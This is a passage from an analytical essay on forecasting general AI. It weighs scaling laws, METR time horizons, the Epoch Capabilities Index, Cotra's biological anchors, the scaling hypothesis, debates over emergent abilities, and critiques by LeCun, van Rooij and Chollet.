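Researchers have also tried to extend scaling laws from predicting error on text to predicting performance on tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 per cent of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists tasks where ability appears suddenly as models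 grow, tasks where larger models do worse, and tasks where performance falls and then recovers.

The same paper also reports a more encouraging result from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that the penalty does correspond to capability when developers hold the pretraining data fixed, even if they change the size or design of the network. But developers don't usually keep the same data from one product to the next, and the finding can't cover abilities that nobody has tested. The next section discusses why better prediction should bring general skill at all.

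A smooth trend line can also mislead developers, as an early scaling law did. Kaplan's team recommended that developers with ten times the computation make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the difference to the earlier experiments' use of one training schedule for runs of every length. The earlier curve was smooth over many orders of magnitude, but developers who followed it built models that were too big for their data.

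### How METR measures time horizons

Many forecasters prefer to measure useful work, because a model's error in predicting text is only distantly related to anything an employer would pay for. METR, a research non-profit, measures how long a task an AI system can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need.

METR's current suite has 228 tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that 157 come from a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems, five are research-engineering projects and 66 are software actions that take less than a minute. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, times them and averages the times of those who succeed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR has no usable times for 29 per cent of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

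An AI system then attempts each task several times, and an automatic scorer records each success or failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and p is the system's chance of completing it. A more capable system has a higher a, while b measures how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half, is 2^(a/b).

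AI systems usually finish a task several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can work unattended for two hours. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so the system doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

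METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, the doubling time since 2019 was similar, at 196 days. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

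Suppose a forecaster starts from a horizon of 16 hours and wants to know when it will reach a working month of 167 hours. That requires log₂(167 / 16), or about 3.4, doublings, which would take about 14 months at four months per doubling and about 24 months at seven. The table shows the same calculation for a week and a year.

| Target | Doublings from 16 hours | At four months each | At seven months each |
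|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) projects dates for the same three targets and describes them as extrapolations that hold if the trend continues. Its error bands come from varying which AI models are included, so they leave out any uncertainty about whether METR chose the right tasks.

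METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score, so its trend line doesn't show that AI will soon do a month of anybody's job. A month of real work usually includes finding out what the client wants and adjusting when that changes. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelance contractor, who knows much less about a project than the people already on it. It also found that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

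Just making the work longer doesn't fix this. METR points out that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. A real 167-hour task would be more like debugging a complicated system where each repair exposes a new fault.

### Work unlike the test tasks

In the 2025 comparison, METR estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's self-driving software to see how far the trend extends beyond its own task suite. Science questions, mathematics contests and programming all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, but they were growing at a similar rate. At four months per doubling, computer use is about two years behind.

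Self-driving was improving much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. At that pace, the 3.4 doublings in the table would take more than five and a half years. For questions about videos, METR concluded that a horizon might not be meaningful, because the length of a video hardly affected how often the models answered correctly.

No domain clearly showed slower-than-exponential growth, and METR interprets the results as support for a similar trend across domains. This is better evidence than one set of software tasks, but many of the human completion times were estimates, and almost all the data came from benchmarks, which METR expects to be easier than real work in the same field. People may also prefer to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are mostly missing from the data.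 METR adds that the date of wide automation will probably depend on the last skills AI acquires, and it studied few domains where AI is far behind.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reported that models could already find facts in texts that would take most people days to read. Yet on simple computer tasks with a median human time of under two minutes, the best systems at the time succeeded a little over 40 per cent of the time. The same system could therefore have a horizon of days or of less than two minutes, depending on the task.

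A larger study casts doubt on task length as the yardstick outside software. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to grade AI answers to more than 6,000 tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. The researchers included only text tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save time. Length made little difference. A model with a 60 per cent chance of producing work that needed no editing had about a 53 per cent chance on a task ten times as long. With the slope that METR typically finds in its software suite, the same increase in length would lower the chance to about 17 per cent.

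METR treats a time horizon as meaningless if b, the slope relating success to task length, is below 0.25 for most of the models tested. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of about 0.08 on the same scale. They found no reliable relationship between task length and success in roughly half of the job families, and they describe the relationship as "not portable across labor market domains".

Their figures also show how a doubling time can mislead. The length of task at which models reached a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend, yet the failure rate took more than two years to halve. Both figures can be true because success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, so a small improvement at every length greatly increases the length at which models reach a given rate. Someone who saw only the doubling time would expect a much more abrupt change than these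 workers are likely to experience, though the change would still be large. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88 to 97 per cent by 2030 for minimally acceptable work if recent progress continues, and they call this an upper bound.

Even within METR's suite, multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth that METR reports, but they see no reason why tasks longer than the suite's maximum of about 30 hours must follow the same pattern. The projection from 16 hours to 167 is another tenfold increase, and most of it lies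 beyond that maximum.

### Combining many tests

Another way to deal with the narrowness of any one test is to combine many. This also deals with the problem that a test becomes less useful as models approach its maximum score. GPT-3 scored about 44 per cent on MMLU in 2020, and by 2024 several models scored above 86 per cent, so MMLU is now of little use for measuring the best models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item-response theory to combine test scores, much as examiners use it to compare pupils who have taken different exams. A program assigns every AI model an ability and every test a difficulty, then adjusts these numbers until they reproduce the known scores as closely as possible. Because some models have taken both older and newer tests, the index can place models with no test in common on one scale.

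Epoch AI's published scores rise from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The increase from o1 to Astra is about 14 points a year. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. The rise has been roughly steady since then.

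The speed-up came at about the time developers began using much more reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step. That may well be the cause, but the index can't show whether it is. A forecaster who extended the line in early 2024 would have predicted too little progress, and she couldn't have foreseen the speed-up from the earlier scores.

The index is broader than METR's horizon, but its scores are harder to interpret, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. The size of a point is a convention, so a gain of 14 points has no everyday meaning, and no score corresponds to AGI. To get a date from the index, a forecaster has to choose a threshold on other grounds. Using a single number for ability also assumes that the tests rank models in much the same order. The index will still rise if models improve quickly at every tested skill but hardly at all at an untested one.

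### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to derive a threshold from biology. In a 2020 report, she estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started from the human brain, the only working example of general intelligence.

Her simplest anchor is the computation a brain does during one human upbringing. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, a common central estimate, this comes to 10^24 operations over a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Her largest anchor is the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, around 10^41 operations. The others lie in between and are estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network that does about as much computation per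 second as a brain.

Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it. She assumed the computation requirement would fall as algorithms improved, then projected how much computation a developer could afford, given the price of chips and the willingness to spend. Her forecast is the year when the affordable amount passes the required amount, with a median around 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that later analyses, which use faster growth in computation and better algorithms, give central estimates around 2030.

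Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The brain also runs on about 20 watts, he noted, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers learn to supply a computer with 20 watts. Two processes can use the same resource so differently that we can't infer how much one needs from how much the other needs. In Yudkowsky's view, matching the brain's computation doesn't explain how to get the brain's abilities, so forecasters can't use it to predict when AI will have them. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar estimate in 1988 and expected computers to match the brain by about 2010.

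Chinchilla offers a rough check on the smallest anchor, the computation in a human upbringing. Its training took about 6 × 10^23 operations by the usual approximation, 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. That is within a factor of two of the anchor, but in 2022 the model answered only two-thirds of the questions on a multiple-choice exam correctly. This is strong evidence against taking the smallest anchor at face value. It is weaker evidence against Cotra, who expected artificial training to be less efficient than a childhood and gave more weight to the larger anchors.

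Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended the report as a way to set bounds on when transformative AI will arrive. He made this case in November 2021, shortly before Yudkowsky's essay appeared, and relied on it again in his reply. He argued that if the anchors cover the plausible range of requirements, and developers will pass most of that range this century, then it is hard to be confident that transformative AI won't arrive by 2100. Exponential growth makes this more plausible than it sounds. Training computation has been growing four- to sixfold a year, and at that rate it would grow from 10^24 to 10^41, a factor of a hundred thousand trillion, in 22 to 28 years. Growth can't continue at that rate for so long, because much of it has come from higher spending.

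Karnofsky's reply works against anyone who is sure that AGI is a century away, but it doesn't remove the need for a mechanism. Having 10^41 operations is useless without a procedure that turns them into intelligence. The obvious candidate is to repeat what evolution did, by running selection over a huge number of simulated creatures. That is a crude mechanism, and the upper bound is only as good as the reasons for thinking it would work. Evolution may have been very lucky, as discussed in the previous section. The lower end isn't a strict bound either, because a cleverer method than the brain's might need much less computation.

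### Why Moore's law was a good bet

People who trust AI trends often compare them to Moore's law. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year. He predicted that this would continue for a decade, reaching 65,000 components in 1975. He then revised his forecast to a doubling about every two years, and chip makers stayed fairly close to that for decades.

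Moore had a mechanism, though a coarse one. Engineers knew they could make components smaller, and he explained why fitting more of them on a chip made each one cheaper. He didn't need to name the inventions that would keep this going. Chip makers later planned their investments around the trend line, which helped the trend continue. METR's chart may be having a similar effect if, as Nguyen and Fithian presume, it has persuaded people that investment in AI will pay off.

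For years, processors ran faster as their transistors shrank, so it was natural to treat speed and transistor count as one trend. In the mid-2000s, clock speeds levelled off because chips were getting too hot, while transistor counts kept rising. A forecaster who extended Moore's law from 2000 would have predicted transistor counts well, but would have been badly wrong about clock speeds if they had used the same trend line.

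This suggests when a trend is good evidence without a detailed mechanism:

1. It measures the thing being forecast, or somebody has tested the link between them.
2. The target isn't far outside the range that people have measured.
3. Whatever has been driving the trend can continue until the forecast date.
4. Forecasters have used the line to predict results that came in later, and the predictions were about right.

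AI trends predict progress fairly well. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at about an hour. Thirteen months later, a seven-month doubling time would have given a horizon of under four hours, and a four-month doubling time would have given between nine and ten. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and gave it a horizon of at least 16 hours. People who expected the trend to flatten were wrong about this measure, and even a four-month doubling time predicted too little growth.

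It is harder to say whether the causes will last. Developers have been multiplying the computation they use over time, so a chart of horizons against release dates can't separate the effect of computation from the effect of time. To do that, researchers need systems for which they know both the computation and the horizon. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found only seven such systems among the 62 he examined. Most of the closed models had no public estimate of training computation, and none of the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had a METR horizon. His sample isn't a complete list, but seven systems are too few to show what would happen to horizons if spending on computation stopped growing. METR doesn't think a levelling-off curve fits the data so far, but it notes that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so the data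 can't show where a ceiling might be.

The biggest difference from Moore's law is that Moore predicted the same quantity he measured, the number of components, while AGI forecasters measure error on text, software tasks or test scores and predict general ability. Nobody has tested the link between those measures and general ability across the abilities that matter. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew from about 4 minutes to over two hours and Epoch's index rose by 24 points, yet both models scored 0 for long-term memory storage in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues.

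A forecaster can therefore use the trend to predict next year's scores on software tasks without listing the remaining obstacles, contrary to the moderate version of the argument in the previous section. To predict AGI, she still needs the list, because AGI has to include abilities that the tests behind her trend line don't measure.

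## How could training on more data produce general ability?

The best-known proposed mechanism is training at scale. According to the scaling hypothesis, a large and fairly simple neural network will become generally capable if developers train it on enough varied data, so they don't need a theory of intelligence. The classic statement is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. In his strong version, developers already have a suitable kind of network and mostly need to make it bigger. The weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, is that computing power matters a great deal but researchers still have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece, for components comparable to the different parts of a brain.

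The strong version explains general ability in four steps:

1. People's writing covers an enormous range of subjects, and it reflects facts and reasoning that the writers don't spell out.
2. Training pushes a network to predict this text. Once the network has picked up the easy patterns, it can only improve by picking up harder ones.
3. Memorising every passage would take too much room, so training favours procedures that work for many passages. These are reusable skills.
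4. A new prompt brings several of these skills into use together, including combinations that never occurred in training.

### From predicting text to having skills

Branwen measures a model's error in bits per character, where guessing a coin flip has an error of one bit. A model that has learned nothing about text has an error of 8 bits per character. The error falls to about 5 when the model learns how common each letter is, and to 3 or 4 when it learns which words exist. Learning which words tend to occur together brings the error below 3, and at about 2 the model's sentences start to make sense. People doing the same task have an error of about 0.7.

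The gains get smaller, but he thinks the last ones matter most. One of his examples is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that can't connect names with pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its prediction error. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is only 0.014 bits per character, although any reader would notice the mistake. Predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer also adds very little to the average error.

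Arithmetic shows why a network might learn procedures. A network can store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take, so memorising is simpler at first. But there are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers and 81 million ways to add two four-digit numbers, and the same procedure for carrying digits works for all of them. With enough sums in the training text, the simplest network that predicts them all does the addition instead of memorising the answers.

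Researchers have found some procedures of this kind inside trained networks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. One pathway estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out its last digit, and the model reuses parts of this machinery in text with no explicit sum. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally identified the state as Texas and answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the internal signal for Texas with the one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is direct evidence that a model can combine separate pieces of knowledge, though the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

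Branwen had doubts about the argument himself. A perfect predictor of human text would have to understand whatever people write about, but that doesn't show that real training comes close to perfection. Getting close might take more text than exists, or the network might use up its capacity on facts and surface patterns. He wrote that the reasoning felt "too much like a magic trick", but GPT-3 persuaded him.

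### Learning from examples in the prompt

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it only to predict text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues tested its arithmetic by giving it a few examples in its prompt. It got about 80 per cent of three-digit additions right, about a quarter of four-digit ones and under 10 per cent of five-digit ones. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found only 17. Some of GPT-3's wrong answers came from failing to carry a one. So it was doing more than looking up answers, but it hadn't learned a procedure that works for numbers of any length.

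Nobody designed GPT-3 to learn from examples in its prompt, but training it to predict text would encourage this. Ordinary text is full of lists, tables, translations and worked exercises, where the early entries reveal a rule that the later ones follow. A network that picks up the rule partway through will predict the rest better. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found part of the mechanism, small components they named induction heads. These look back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. They form quite suddenly during training, at about the time the model gets better at using its context.

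The scaling hypothesis explains breadth better than it explains lasting learning, because nothing in the four steps changes the weights after training ends. The hypothesis also doesn't tell a forecaster what a future model will learn. Branwen projected how far the error of a future GPT-4 would fall, but when he asked what such a model would learn, his answer was "I don't know", and he knew of nobody who did.

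### More combinations than examples

No body of text can contain every combination of skills that a model might need. Suppose there are 10,000 basic skills, such as interpreting a pronoun or knowing how permits work, and every passage uses four of them. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens would make 2.8 billion passages of 500 tokens. Each passage would contain six pairs of skills, four sets of three and one set of four.

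| Skills combined | Possible combinations | Largest share that the passages could show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 2 | 50 million | 100% |
| 3 | 167 billion | 6.7% |
| 4 | 416 trillion | 0.0007% |

Ten times as much text would raise the last figure to only 0.007 per cent. If a model can handle even a tenth of the sets of four, nearly all of those it handles are new to it. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, make this argument against the view that language models only repeat what was in their training data. They try to show that a model gains this kind of ability as its prediction error falls.

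Arora and Goyal start from misunderstandings. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a person knows at once that "they" are the councilmen. A model that gives the two groups equal probability has an error of one bit when asked who "they" are. Arora and Goyal assume that such misunderstandings account for nearly all of a model's avoidable error, which is the error beyond what an ideal predictor would still make. This helps explain why small reductions in total error can matter. In the previous section's example, a hundredfold increase in computation lowered the total error by less than 5 per cent but cut the avoidable part by more than half, from 0.157 to 0.069.

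The next step is to infer a model's failure rates on individual skills from its error rate on passages. If a model makes mistakes on 10 per cent of passages, those mistakes might be concentrated in a few skills or spread across all of them. Arora and Goyal assume that the skills needed for each passage are chosen at random, which limits how concentrated the mistakes can be in any large group of skills. With eight skills per passage, their inequality implies that at least 80 per cent of skills have a failure rate no higher than about 31 per cent.

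They extend this to combinations of skills by joining passages together. If scaling up halves the avoidable error, two joined passages contain about as many mistakes as one did before, so the theory's guarantee for single skills now holds for pairs. They estimate that halving the error takes about ten times as many weights and ten times as much data. Another tenfold increase in both would extend the guarantee to sets of four.

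In 2023, Dingli Yu and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, tested the idea by asking models to write a short text on a random topic that used a random set of skills, such as metaphor and self-serving bias. GPT-4 sometimes succeeded with five skills at once, and they calculated that it was unlikely to have seen many of those combinations in training.

The weakest assumption is that skills are drawn at random, because some skills almost never appear together in real text. A theorem about typical combinations provides little evidence about unusual ones, which may be the ones that original research needs. Arora and Goyal also assume the scaling law, and they say their theory can't predict how fast a model will improve in a particular field.

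### Skills learned one at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, try to explain the scaling law itself. They suggest that a model's knowledge comes in separate units, or quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not. A model learns the most useful quanta first. If we rank them by usefulness, the share of predictions that need the kth one is proportional to

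1 / k^(α+1)

and a model that has learned the first n has an avoidable error proportional to

1 / n^α

If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, a model ten times larger learns ten times as many quanta, and avoidable error follows a smooth curve as models grow, like the one developers observe. That curve would then be the sum of many small jumps.

This version of the hypothesis could help forecasters predict when a model will acquire a skill. If a skill takes 1,000 examples to learn and one passage in a billion uses it, a model should acquire it after about a trillion passages. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting abilities this way, but it's hard to see how anyone would count the passages that teach a model to run a research project. The hypothesis also implies that a model can run out of skills to learn. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the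 hypothesis to developers who have to reuse their text, and assumes that repeating text adds no new rare skills. In that case, making the model larger helps less and less.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem made up of 500 small tasks, some far more common than others. In each task, a network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. It learned each task rather abruptly, starting with the common ones, while its average error fell smoothly. In real language models, a few tokens became predictable all at once as the models grew, but predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes. That could mean most predictions depend on many quanta, or that there are no quanta. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns is discrete.

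Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for steps in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion weights. They tracked the error on individual tokens, each in its own context. It typically stayed high, fell during a fairly short part of training and then levelled off, and the sum of these drops reproduced the smooth overall curve. Some of this pattern comes from the method, because they fitted an S-shaped curve to each token, and such a curve always has one main drop. It is more convincing that when they used the timing of the drops to choose training material, the overall error fell 11 per cent faster. But predicting a token is much less than having a skill. The quanta model also fits some results poorly. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), it predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates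 the effect of more training steps.

Skills may also depend on each other. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked open models on 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then writing it in capitals. Models from four families reached a fixed accuracy on these tasks in similar orders and usually mastered a combination after its parts.

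Multiplication explains part of that order. If a model gets each of two steps right 80 per cent of the time, independently, it gets both right 64 per cent of the time, so it will normally reach 80 per cent on the combination later. More surprisingly, Liu and colleagues could predict how a model would progress on a combination without testing the model on it. They compared the network's internal activity on that task with its activity on other tasks, and their predictions accounted for 68 to 84 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. A method that did this for skills like research or management would be more useful to a forecaster than any trend line, but so far it works only on tiny tasks. The order also stopped being similar across models when they measured success against each model's best score.

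### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

If skills come in units, some abilities should appear without much warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Extrapolating from the small models' scores would not have predicted this improvement.

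GPT-3's result on one test shows how hard it is to recognise a real obstacle. The test was to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the cause was the network's design, which processes text in only one direction, or its training on next-token prediction. Google's PaLM, which took about eight times as much computation to train, then beat chance without a change to either.

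Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, blame the scoring. Suppose that an answer has L tokens and counts as right only if every token is right. If p is the chance of getting each token right, and the tokens are independent, then

accuracy = p^L

If a model gets each token right with probability p, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts its accuracy on a five-token answer from 3 to 17 per cent, and raising p to 0.9 lifts it to 59 per cent. Steady improvement in the model can therefore look like a sudden jump in its score. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, the arithmetic of the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. When they used more test questions, they found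 that even the small models did slightly better than chance.

Later experiments suggest that scoring explains many of the jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their error on text instead of their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the error fell below a certain level, even with a continuous score.

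Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that chance also affects whether a model gains an ability. They trained hundreds of small networks of different sizes. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The networks were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, they split into a group that could do it and a group that couldn't, and the split remained when performance was measured with a continuous score. The share of successful networks rose gradually with size. Training only one network of each size could therefore show a smooth rise or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. Developers are in much the same position, since they can't afford to train their largest models many times.

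These were small networks, and a similar experiment with language models mostly tested whether they had learned to answer in multiple-choice format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes whether emergent abilities appear suddenly as contested. The dispute matters less for forecasting than it seems. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a finer score can reveal progress early, but an employer who needs a correct answer cares about p^L, and a forecaster still has to know how fast p will rise. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that small models were improving while their scores stayed flat, but they couldn't use this to predict when the scores would jump.

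### Why do scores rise together?

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others that look quite different. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto analysed the scores of dozens of public models and found that a single factor accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation. Psychologists see a weaker version of this pattern in people, and some take it as evidence of general intelligence.

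A model's general ability could come from one ability that many tasks share. Du and colleagues found that models with the same error in predicting text did equally well on a variety of tasks, regardless of size, if they had the same training text and type of network. Better prediction seems to improve many abilities at once, as the scaling hypothesis implies.

But a common cause can raise scores on different tests without producing a common ability. Among children aged four to sixteen, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Model scores may rise together because newer models have more of everything, including practice at the kinds of question on the tests. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, checked this by giving more than fifty older and newer models the same extra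 practice. On MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, most of the newer models' advantage disappeared.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The best way to tell them apart is to look at abilities that developers haven't targeted and that don't help a model predict text. A common ability should improve those too. The lack of progress on long-term memory from GPT-4 to GPT-5 suggests that the common ability covers much less than general intelligence would.

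### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun agrees that most learning comes from prediction. He once compared intelligence to a cake, with learning without labels as the cake itself and reinforcement learning as only the cherry, and Branwen borrowed the image to praise GPT-3. But LeCun thinks language models predict the wrong thing.

Yann LeCun argues that text captures little of the world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models of 2024 had from text. But most of the child's visual data is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth become generally intelligent without any of it. So the comparison doesn't show that text is insufficient, although it may explain why language models have trouble with physical tasks.

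LeCun has also argued that errors build up as a model writes. If each token has a chance e of taking an answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that probability is 37 per cent after 1,000 tokens and almost zero after 10,000. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. That assumption does not hold for reasoning models, which now write thousands of tokens on a hard mathematics problem and often get it right, partly because reinforcement learning rewards a correct final answer even when the model reaches it after noticing an error.

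LeCun's objection about planning is stronger. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes that an intelligent system needs a world model, a component that predicts what would happen if the system took some action. The system can then compare the predicted results of several plans and choose the best. He wants the world model to predict an abstract summary of the next situation, because most details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, are unpredictable and irrelevant.

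Training a network to predict sequences can give it a world model, at least of a small world. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. But a network can also predict a pattern well without learning what causes it. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted them well. They then trained it further to output the forces on the planets, and its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity.

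The orbit result counts against the claim that a network has to understand something to predict it well. A defender of the scaling hypothesis could fairly reply that the network had seen only orbits, and that more varied data might have forced it towards Newton's law. But the defender should say how much variety would be enough, because otherwise no failure could count against the hypothesis. LeCun's own alternative also depends on scale. In 2025, his colleagues at Meta trained a model of the kind he favours on over a million hours of video, then used it to plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects. Scaling could therefore be the right mechanism even if he is right about language models.

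### A proof that it can't work

Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim that no amount of scale will produce human-like cognition, because learning it from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer who has perfect data about how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method. She only has to find a program that does somewhat better than chance at behaving as a person might. They prove that if some method could always do this in a reasonable time, it would also solve a problem that computer scientists believe has no fast solution. As situations get more complicated, the time she needs would soon exceed what is physically possible.

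Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. To connect learning with the hard problem, van Rooij and colleagues have to let the pairs of situations and behaviours follow almost any pattern, including patterns designed to be as hard to learn as possible. Human behaviour is one particular pattern, and it may be much easier to learn because it has regularities that a neural network might be well suited to picking up.

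Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Cryptographers can produce sequences that no known method can predict, but a language model can still predict recipes. Existing models also predict human writing far better than chance. This is a reason to doubt that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, though it doesn't refute a theorem about how the computation required grows with complexity. To repair the proof, its defenders would need to define human-like behaviour precisely enough to show that every practical learning method, whatever its biases, must fail on it.

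## Do skills learned in training carry over to unfamiliar tasks?

If broad training produces general ability, a trained model should be able to handle tasks its training didn't prepare it for. High scores on familiar tasks can't show that it does, because developers can raise those scores by training the model more on such tasks. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) makes this argument and proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill instead of how much skill it has.

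### Chollet's measure

In simplified form, each task adds to a system's intelligence in proportion to

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information that the system contains before it starts on the task. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test departs from the practice, and Chollet defines it by the lengths of computer programs. Let T be the shortest program that handles the practice cases perfectly, and S the shortest one that does well enough on the test. Then

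generalisation difficulty = H(S | T) / H(S)

where H(S) is the length of S and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that turns T into S. The full measure also takes account of what the system contained at the start, so a developer gains nothing by building in the answer.

In one of Chollet's examples, a system has to label points on a line. The training examples label −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true". The simplest rule that fits them is "true if above zero", but this rule fails on the test, where −0.1 is also "true". A program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets −0.1 right, although it is longer. If the simplest rule had also passed the test, the task's difficulty would have been zero and the task would have added nothing to the system's score.

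On Chollet's measure, if two systems reach the same skill at equally difficult tasks but one needs three times as much information, that system scores a third as high. Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet meant it as a guide for designing tests.

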